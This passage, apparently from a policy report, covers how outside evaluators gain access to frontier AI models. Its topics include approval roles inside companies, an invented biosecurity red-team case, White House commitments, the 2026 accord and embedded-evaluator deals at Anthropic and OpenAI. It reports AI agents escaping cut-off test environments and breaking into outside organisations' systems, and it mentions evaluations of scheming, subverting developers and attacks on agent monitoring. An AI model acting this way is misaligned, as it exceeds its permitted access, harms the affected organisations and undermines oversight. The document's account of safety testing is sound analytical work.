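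Korbak clearly had permission to talk to METR, because OpenAI had given him that task. It is still disputed what material he could discuss and which channels he could use. He and his colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time" and that he followed them as they stood. That resembles an argument for actual authority under California's definition, which includes authority that a company carelessly lets its agent believe he has.

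Such an argument might help an outsider hold the company to something Korbak had promised, but it would not necessarily protect his job. Californian employers can usually dismiss an employee without giving a reason, even one who had the authority to commit the company to a test. There are exceptions, such as the ban on retaliating against someone who reports lawbreaking.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not cut METR off, since METR was among the four groups in the November announcement. METR also reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. But Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and lost informal contact would be much harder to see than a cancelled contract. The letter asks OpenAI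 to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. Until a company does this, a tester can protect a sponsor by asking for written permission that covers the people, the material and the messaging app.

### Who can approve, and who can block

An authoriser is a person or body whose approval is enough to commit the company to a particular kind of test. A veto-holder can't commit the company but can stop it from taking part. The same person can be an authoriser for one test and a veto-holder for another, and job titles are a poor guide to who will support or resist a test. Glaese ran safety research at OpenAI, yet she wanted to restrict what METR could see.

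The table shows what people in each role can usually do, though companies differ and there is little evidence for some roles. Entries marked "inference" are based on what people in that job normally control.

| Role | Can usually grant | Can block | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or red-team lead | Staff time and technical help | A test that depends on the team's work | Hindustan Times: Korbak argued for more access for METR, but OpenAI limited the inquiry |
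| Product owner | Time before launch, and engineers to prepare the model | A test that would delay the launch | Inference; SecureBio's four days with Astra show how little time a tester may get |
| Security chief | Accounts, devices and approved channels | Access that fails security checks | OpenAI attaches strict security conditions to sensitive access |
| General counsel | Contract terms, and perhaps a signature on routine agreements | Terms that expose the company to lawsuits or endanger its secrets | Cattell says lawyers did not understand the DEF CON plan; Anthropic may withhold material from reviewers to protect its legal rights |
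| Communications | Public statements and help with publication | A public event or announcement | Cattell's remark about communications staff at unnamed companies |
| Public policy | Introductions to officials and advice on government requests | Usually only the government's part in a test | Inference |
| Responsible-AI officer | Public backing, and approval where company policy requires it | Contracts that conflict with the safety policy | Anthropic's scaling officer reviews major contracts; Fox Business quotes Crampton speaking for Microsoft |
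| Chief executive | A pledge for the whole company, and final approval | Almost any test | Altman's pledge; Anthropic's chief executive approves Risk Reports jointly with the scaling officer |
| Board or safety committee | Changes to policy, and sometimes the choice of reviewers | Policy changes and reviewers that need its consent | Anthropic's board approves policy changes, and its trust approves reviewers |

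The middle rows matter most to someone preparing a request. A sponsor usually knows the safety team and may be able to get a message to the chief executive, but the lawyers and security staff will decide whether the agreement is workable. It makes sense for them to be more cautious than the safety team, because they bear the blame if something leaks while the safety team gets most of the benefit from a good test.

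### Whether every test needs the chief executive

Cattell's remark in the AI Village recap about the "highest levels" was about an event that the White House planned to announce. A private test of the same models might not have needed the chief executive.

Joining would still have needed more than the red team's consent. The lawyers and communications staff failed to see the point of the exercise in the winter of 2022–23, before the White House was involved. They could apparently stop a company from joining even though nobody had yet asked its chief executive to sign anything. For a public event on released models, mid-level approval may therefore be both necessary and sufficient, though no developer has confirmed this.

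OpenAI's contract terms are further evidence that small tests need less approval. One published excerpt lets academic researchers include results from a generally available model in noncommercial publications without written approval, but requires that approval for results from an unreleased version. The company evidently worries less about findings that any customer could have made.

The number of tests also suggests that Altman did not approve each assessor personally, although OpenAI does not say who did. For GPT-5 alone, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming, attempts to escape oversight, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, and invited a panel of biology experts. It described its published contract clauses as illustrative excerpts from its agreements with such groups. Companies write reusable terms partly so that senior people don't have to negotiate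 every deal.

Approval from the top still leaves some things unsettled. OpenAI's statement of 9 October described people "across the company" working to get the promised partnerships running. In the Hugging Face inquiry, an argument over how much METR would see followed the leaders' agreement. A chief executive's public promise makes it difficult for people below to refuse outright, but they can still narrow the test until it is of little use.

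The level of approval needed probably rises with what the company stands to lose. A research manager may be able to arrange a confidential test of a released model within an existing budget and standard contract. A named public event involves lawyers and communications staff, and a White House announcement involves the chief executive. Giving outsiders an unreleased model without safeguards may need senior approval even if the test stays confidential.

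### An illustration: six weeks with an unreleased model

In an invented case, a biosecurity nonprofit asks a developer for six weeks of access to an unreleased model without safeguards. The nonprofit's four biologists want to find out how much the model could help someone make a pathogen. The developer plans to launch the model in fifteen weeks.

The safety lead likes the idea and becomes the internal sponsor. She can offer two engineers to support the testers, but she can't promise access to the model. Her most useful contribution is a short written case for removing the safeguards. She also writes down what the company will do differently if the results are bad, because every other reviewer will ask.

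The product owner worries about the launch date. Six weeks is 30 working days, more than the 20 that the AEF-1 standard treats as a common minimum. He won't hold the finished model for that long, but he can supply an earlier checkpoint. The biologists point out that later training could make the model more capable. They agree to do most of the work on the checkpoint and repeat their most worrying tests on the final version in the last three days.

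The security chief refuses to send access keys to the nonprofit's own computers, since anyone who stole them could ask anything of a model that never refuses. She offers company laptops, named accounts and one approved messaging channel, and she wants to record every session. The biologists object that the recordings would show the safety team exactly how they work. They agree to be recorded once she promises to keep the recordings from the safety team until the report is finished.

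The general counsel's first draft of the contract treats everything the unreleased model produces as confidential. The nonprofit notices that it might never be able to publish if the company cancels the launch. The general counsel agrees that the nonprofit may release a summary after a fixed date, whether or not the model is on sale. She keeps the right to remove trade secrets and instructions that would help an attacker, but gives up the right to remove a conclusion merely because it is embarrassing. She also has to settle who pays if a tester leaks the model's answers, which takes longer than the rest of the contract.

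Because the test is private, the communications director asks only for ten days' notice before the summary comes out. He would have fought a public event. The head of public policy learns that a government team wants the same checkpoint during the same weeks. She can't approve the nonprofit's test, but she can schedule the two groups to work with the engineers on different days.

The responsible-AI officer checks the agreement against the company's published safety policy. She asks who will receive the results and when, because a report that arrives after the launch decision can't influence it. At her request, the contract requires the biologists to report serious findings immediately to the executive who decides on the release, as well as to the safety lead.

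The general counsel can sign ordinary research contracts herself, but she takes the red-teaming contract to the chief executive because of the harm a leak would do. He approves it and authorises her to sign. The board hears about it at its next meeting but doesn't vote, because the company's policy doesn't reserve the decision for the board, though another company's policy might.

The approvals have taken seven weeks. Testing will take six more, which leaves two to fix problems before the launch. If the lawyers had taken three weeks longer, testing would have ended a week after the launch without anyone refusing the request. The nonprofit's last change to the contract therefore replaces "up to six weeks, where feasible" with a start date and a minimum of 30 working days, so that the product owner can't cut testing to four weeks when the launch date moves.

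## What a government announcement does

At the end of March 2023, no developer had firmly agreed to let the DEF CON crowd attack its models. Five weeks later, the White House named seven companies that would take part and an eighth that would run the platform. Anyone planning a similar test might conclude that the way to get developers to agree is to have a government announce it. The argument goes like this:

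1. Some employees want their company to take part but can't commit it.
2. A planned government announcement sends the decision to people who can.
3. A public date and a list of names make it costly to stay away.
4. The announcement therefore turns staff interest into a company commitment.

Cattell's history for the AI Village directly supports the first half of this. He doesn't mention any disadvantage to staying away, but one would help explain why the companies agreed at nearly the same time.

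### How well the argument fits 2023

Cattell twice describes employees who were keener than their companies, first in the winter and then at Cohere and Meta in May. Some of them were his friends, and they may have been more encouraging to him than they were in meetings at work. An announcement also can't make employees willing. If nobody at a company wants a test, the chief executive can still promise one, but the people who have to prepare the model may treat it as an interruption.

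The White House's involvement moved the decision to more senior people, but Cattell mentions this to explain why he still had no agreements at the end of March, so the planned announcement was slowing him down at that point. Sending a decision upward helps when the chief executive can overrule whoever is blocking it. It can hurt when a research manager could have approved a quiet test alone, because the chief executive must consider the politics of the event as well as its usefulness, and may say no.

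The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a company suffers by staying away. The White House named only the companies that had agreed, so a reader couldn't tell whether a missing company had declined, was still reading the contract or had never been contacted. OpenAI's absence would have been news in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, but few people would have noticed that Cohere was missing. The pressure therefore falls mostly on companies that people expect to see on the list.

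A public list probably has more effect on the companies already on it, so an announcement may be better at keeping companies in than at bringing them in. The parties were still negotiating details after 4 May, when any withdrawal would have been obvious, and all seven companies stayed.

The White House is also unlikely to have named a company that had refused, so the list shows who had agreed by 4 May, but not why. The prospect of the announcement could have persuaded them in April, and the timing fits. But by then the organisers also had a successful student trial, a designer for the challenges and a platform from Scale AI, any of which could have made it easier to agree.

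The closest available comparison is with the following year's event. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) contrasts the 2023 exercise, which grew out of a "high-profile partnership with the White House", with a less flashy and more procedural successor. Participants attacked models from eight providers in 2023 but only one model in 2024. That drop would be expected if the White House's involvement had helped bring developers in, but the 2024 organisers were also trying to simulate a realistic evaluation and may not have wanted eight models.

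### What sixteen companies promised the White House

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted much broader voluntary commitments, meant to ensure that their products were safe before release, according to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023). In September, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients convened eight more companies to announce a second round, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The eight were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

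The companies promised a detailed red-teaming regime for every major public release within the commitments' scope, "including drawing on independent domain experts". They also promised to publish the results of adversarial testing. But they could choose the experts and decide how much access to give them. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it would not have applied to a company's next model if that model only matched GPT-4. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

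*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough check on what the companies did afterward. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations, agreeing on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024.

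The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The scores for red-teaming were lower than the overall average:

| What the company had to show | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| External red-teaming | 8: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Red-teaming of all the risk areas in the commitment | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |
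| Published results of adversarial testing, internal or external | 5: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Non-public information shared with government | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |

The eight companies in the top row are the same signatories that supplied a model or the platform for the DEF CON exercise. Microsoft, which took part without supplying a model, isn't among them. Wang and colleagues cite the exercise in Anthropic's entry, next to its work with biosecurity experts, and the match suggests that some of the other companies also got their point for it. If so, the announcement of one weekend event led to more visible evidence of outside testing than a general promise covering every major release. The score of eight out of 16 would also look generous, because taking part in one event falls well short of what the companies promised.

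A company that scored zero in this study may still have done testing, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of it. Adobe, for example, worked with outside security researchers, partly through a bug bounty, but Wang and colleagues didn't count that as organised red-teaming. Companies had never promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments, and some may have had security reasons not to. Some totals also differ between the paper's text and its figures, so small gaps between companies' scores mean little.

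The study can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the September group. Wang and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the early signatories' business already fitted the commitments better. Officials had drafted the terms in consultation with technology leaders, and the companies may already have been following most of them, according to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article written when the first seven signed. Both points support the objection that announcements attract companies that were already willing.

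Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments, which had no monitoring system or penalties. They recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making commitments, explaining what they did for each one and whether they would have done it anyway. Without such a report, a government can announce success on the day of signing and nobody can easily contradict it later.

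### From summits to signed agreements

International summits produced promises from a wider range of companies. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, led to a declaration that called for more transparency from developers and better public capacity for testing. Only governments signed it (29, by Wang and colleagues' count), so anything developers promised at the summit was separate.

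UK AISI, the British testing institute, got extensive access to OpenAI's models and safeguards in the summer of 2025, more than a year and a half after the summit. The institute had built up its own expertise and working relationships in the meantime. The summit may have started that process without itself persuading OpenAI to give access to a particular model.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The others were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, which added developers from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The companies promised better risk management, more accountability and enough transparency towards outsiders. A company can make progress on all of these broad aims without giving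 any particular tester access to a model.

The first American agreements with more definite terms involved only OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed memoranda of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The memoranda allowed the institute to test their models directly for risks, and Anthropic provided new models both before and after release. Because of these agreements, they were the only companies to meet Wang and colleagues' standard for sharing information with government. All 16 companies had joined a consortium run by the institute, but the researchers found no evidence that members gave the government non-public information through it.

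By the end of 2024, two of the 16 companies that had made promises to the White House had agreements giving the government's testers access to their models. That comparison is a little unfair, since companies such as Adobe and Salesforce weren't building the models that worried the institute most. Google and Microsoft are harder to excuse. They were among the first seven signatories but didn't reach agreements with the American centre until May 2026, almost three years after their promise. xAI reached one at the same time, two years after signing in Seoul.

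The work with OpenAI and Anthropic did produce some published results. OpenAI's account of how the centre's testers took over ChatGPT Agent in 2025 is unusually specific about the flaws and the repairs. But OpenAI wrote the account itself, after fixing the flaws, and a company has less reason to publish a test that finds a problem it can't fix.

### The agreements and the order of 2026

CAISI, as the American centre was then called, announced the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. They also allow testing in classified environments, which matters when the tests draw on government secrets about weapons or cyberattacks. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives feedback on the evaluations. According to its announcement, CAISI had also renegotiated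 its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

The renegotiation shows that the terms of a signed agreement can change. After a new administration changed the centre's name and priorities, the companies accepted new terms rather than lose the relationship. This suggests that the agreements had become useful to them, or at least that leaving would have been awkward.

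CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations but didn't list them. The number is good evidence that developers were handing over models, because CAISI couldn't have completed that many evaluations if developers had only promised access. But outsiders can't tell from the total which companies took part, how long the testers had or whether any company changed a release because of the results.

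CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI after reaching them, so the announcement doesn't explain why the companies agreed. The administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of new models at the time, and that prospect may have persuaded them. A company facing mandatory review has a good reason to accept a voluntary arrangement, which it can negotiate and might leave later. It may also hope that voluntary testing will persuade officials that a mandatory review is unnecessary.

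On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to Newsday (2026). EY, the accounting and consulting firm, noted that the order formalised access that some developers had already granted in May.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access. Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier, saying he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. In PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the consultant Craig McDonogh attributes the delay to pushback from industry figures, including David Sacks,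 an investor and former White House AI adviser. According to EY, White House officials had also raised concerns.

The argument for announcements relies on the government putting pressure on companies, but in this case companies also put pressure on the government. A president who wants to announce a voluntary scheme needs companies to join it, which gives them a say in what he announces. The cut from 90 days to 30 made it easier for companies to agree, but also reduced what the government would get if they did.

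Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just over the AEF-1 standard's 20, so a full month would be workable for many tests. But the order's month is a maximum, and a developer that offers one week is still within that limit. The access is for the government, so a nonprofit that wants to test the same model still has to negotiate its own time.

### A framework that outsiders couldn't read

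The administration called the major developers to the White House on 4 August to settle how the reviews would work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, among others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the meeting led to a new voluntary framework, which the government kept private. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

A month later, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that would give the government priority access to frontier models.

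A document that explained exactly what the government tests for, and with which tools, could help attackers as well as developers preparing for the test. That would justify withholding the technical annexes, but there seems to be less reason to keep secret how long a test lasts, who can take part and what happens when a company doesn't cooperate.

Secrecy also removes most of the public pressure that is supposed to make announcements work. If outsiders know only who attended a meeting, and not what each company agreed to do, they can't tell when a company does less. Officials would still know who had failed to attend or had handed over a model late, so companies that regularly deal with the White House might feel some private pressure. And if the terms are secret, a smaller developer that wants to cooperate may not know what cooperation involves.

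### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, was closer to the 2023 public announcement. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Microsoft did not sign, although it had accepted government testing in May.

The one-page accord describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of its board is to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these as voluntary commitments that create no new legal requirement.

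The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the short clause about outsiders, under which an auditor or evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That describes an audit of the company's safety systems, which might or might not include attacking them. An auditor could satisfy the clause by reading logs and interviewing staff, but a red team that tried to get a model to misbehave without setting off the company's alarms could also satisfy it, and would probably learn more about whether the alarms work.

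Each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The four layers don't require them to publish the auditor's reports, which go to the board committee. The clause also doesn't specify how much access the auditor gets or for how long, so companies that disagree about what outside testing should involve can all sign it in good faith.

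Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Those descriptions are fair, since six chief executives made the promise publicly and in the president's presence. Abandoning it would be embarrassing, but only if someone checked whether the companies were keeping it.

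On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said eight days later that the government was "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He was describing an option the group was considering, and the accord gives officials no such power.

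Members of the group met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House afterwards gave more definite dates. It said the companies had agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways, all by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

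In September the companies promised to work with an auditor but gave no date. Two months later they had a deadline, which officials could ask for because the promise was already public. This gives some support to the idea that announcements lead to commitments. However, the deadline is only for hiring the auditor, and a company can meet it without having given the auditor any models or logs.

Complying with the accord also takes more work for some companies than others. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made their own agreements with outside evaluators by December, so they may need to do little beyond what they had planned. A new contract at Nvidia or Meta would be better evidence that the accord had an effect, particularly if the auditor could describe what the company let it see.

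### The centre that is supposed to do the testing

Government announcements can also bring in companies faster than the government can test their models. In the May announcement, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the new agreements would help the centre expand its work. By 21 July he had resigned after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). His predecessor was dismissed in April after only days in the role.

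In November the Associated Press reported that the centre, now called CAISSI, still had no permanent head and that the director of its parent institute was filling in. It had lost staff and stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress had begun asking why it no longer released reports on particular AI systems. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. These details come from the AP story, which La Nación carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

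Officials at the centre had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP this and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

An earlier report suggests the same. On 12 October the news site The Information wrote that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told the site that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to White House decisions about AI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials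 to move to White House*. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, so the move may have had his support.

Critics fear that the White House could change or soften findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the AP that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The AP reported no case of anyone altering a finding, but an outsider would have trouble detecting one without published results.

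The change could also affect developers' willingness to take part. A company hands over an unreleased model without safeguards partly because it expects technical specialists to test it and keep the results confidential. If those specialists work closely with the president's staff, the company has to consider whether the results could affect a contract, a regulatory dispute or the treatment of a competitor. It may still agree, since the White House is harder to refuse than a small office in the Commerce Department, but its lawyers then have a reason to limit what the testers see.

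The AP also mentions, without naming anyone who holds it, the more hopeful view that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This view has some merit, since CAISI's small budget and empty top job suggest that independence inside the Commerce Department wasn't helping it much. White House support helped the DEF CON organisers get answers from companies that had ignored them, and it could also help government testers who need access to a model sooner or for longer. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one developer saw some advantage in a stronger tester.

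More prominence would help the centre get models, but developers were already supplying them before the order, the framework and the accord. In November the centre lacked a permanent director and a budget close to its British counterpart's, and it had stopped publishing its findings. Closeness to the president could plausibly fix the first two problems, but it might make it harder for the centre to publish an awkward result about a company whose chief executive has just signed an accord with him.

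## Incidents, rival firms and the 2026 promises to admit evaluators

On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. They signed the White House Accord seventeen days later, so it is unlikely to explain the promises, though it may have helped turn them into contracts. Pressure also came from outside government. Both companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and once one chief executive had made his promise, the other had to decide whether to match it.

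### What the incidents changed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been cut off from it, and had then entered outside organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Incidents like these help an internal sponsor by showing that the company's own checks missed something. The company also gains less from secrecy once the embarrassing part is public. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face attack before either chief executive had promised embedded evaluators. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according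 to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation.

The incidents also gave cautious lawyers new arguments against admitting outside evaluators. ITPro named Irregular, an outside testing firm, as the source of the "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a lawyer could argue that outsiders had been part of the problem. California sued OpenAI in November, the same week the company announced its evaluators. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI now faced an actual lawsuit in which an evaluator's notes might help the other side.

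Some of the pressure came from employees. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced that he had left Anthropic because he believed neither was acting responsibly. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay.

### A promise and its echo

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems were starting to help build their successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. According to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *We must slow the pace*, he thought that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage.

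His plan had three steps. Anthropic committed "unilaterally" to the first, which was to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and assess models during training. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, and the third was for their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

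Amodei expected the second step to go better with the "verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A company that slows down wants to know that its competitors are doing the same, which it can't easily check from outside. Amodei therefore had a practical reason to want rivals to admit evaluators too, along with the usual incentive to make Anthropic look more responsible than they did.

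Sam Altman replied the same day that evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would "do the same". He also said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, so he may already have been considering something similar. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". As Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, Musk did not commit to any particular policy.

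Altman's promise was easy to make that day because he didn't have to say how many evaluators OpenAI would admit, when they would start, or which employee's access theirs would resemble. If he had stayed silent, journalists covering the essay would probably have asked why.

### The argument over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a competitor. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

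Both companies disputed parts of this. OpenAI said it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, because evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, which suggests that Reuters' sources were right about at least some of the talks. One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic had changed its position in talks with some evaluators.

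On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, along with three tiers of access for outside evaluators:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier.
2. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information. They can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact parts of their reports and they may challenge those redactions publicly.
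3. Evaluators in the third tier get access roughly equal to an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), a Spanish-language report, names METR as the only group in it.

The tiers make it easier for a company to agree to a first test, because it can start small and give more access to evaluators it comes to trust. METR had spent about a year working up to this level. It reviewed a pilot risk report in October 2025, and in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator in the first tier has a reason to avoid annoying it.

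The first tier also falls short of Anthropic's own standard. According to Infobae, the company said outside evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio doesn't have that freedom to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review.

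METR's terms are much better. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and can redact only information in narrow categories defined in advance. As long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted, METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, so readers can at least learn of any objection.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, whereas METR had sent six people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He still preferred six people to none, and accepted that small teams find real problems in the areas they have time to examine. He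 worried that readers would take a clean report on those areas to cover the whole company. Anthropic can't fix that with better access alone, because employee-level access also gives the six people more documents to read.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November divide the work among four groups. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for how well it does at a task. Transluce, another evaluation group, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which makes tools for analysing what happens inside a model, will help monitor and debug training runs.

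Apollo's six researchers have four months to examine four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results, and can query models saved partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.

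Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the agreement, had proposed that evaluators set out to confirm or disprove a developer's safety claims, so the focus on particular claims was not simply a restriction that OpenAI imposed. Testing particular claims gives readers a definite answer about each one, but it can miss a danger that nobody thought to turn into a claim.

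OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about evaluators' conversations with employees. It chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee outside that group approaches the evaluators, they have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The attestation rule also limits what Apollo can publish from these conversations. Anthropic employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for the excluded categories.

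The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of OpenAI's four assessors. It draws on Reuters and Infobae for Anthropic, and on Mowshowitz, UA.News, ITPro and Boise State Public Radio for OpenAI. It also draws on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A dash marks a term missing from these reports.

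| Term | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo | OpenAI: METR | OpenAI: Transluce | OpenAI: Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People admitted | Six | Six | – | – | – |
| Duration | – (Amodei had promised "permanent" access) | Four months | – (the first phase covers one training run) | – | – |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Code, data, checkpoints and monitoring records for agreed models and periods | Checkpoints, activity logs and monitoring records from one run | Pre-approved models and safety documents | Model internals and training runs |
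| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Employees OpenAI selects | – | Pre-approved researchers | – |
| Who sets the questions | METR | Apollo, within agreed claims | METR, within the chosen run and agreed access | – | – (the work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers) |
| Who pays | METR, from its own funds | – | METR takes no money from AI companies | – | – |
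| Publication without approval | Yes, after any redactions | Yes, after redactions, but staff remarks need attestation or independent proof | Yes, after redactions | Yes, after redactions | Yes, after redactions |
| Redaction rights | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |

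### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

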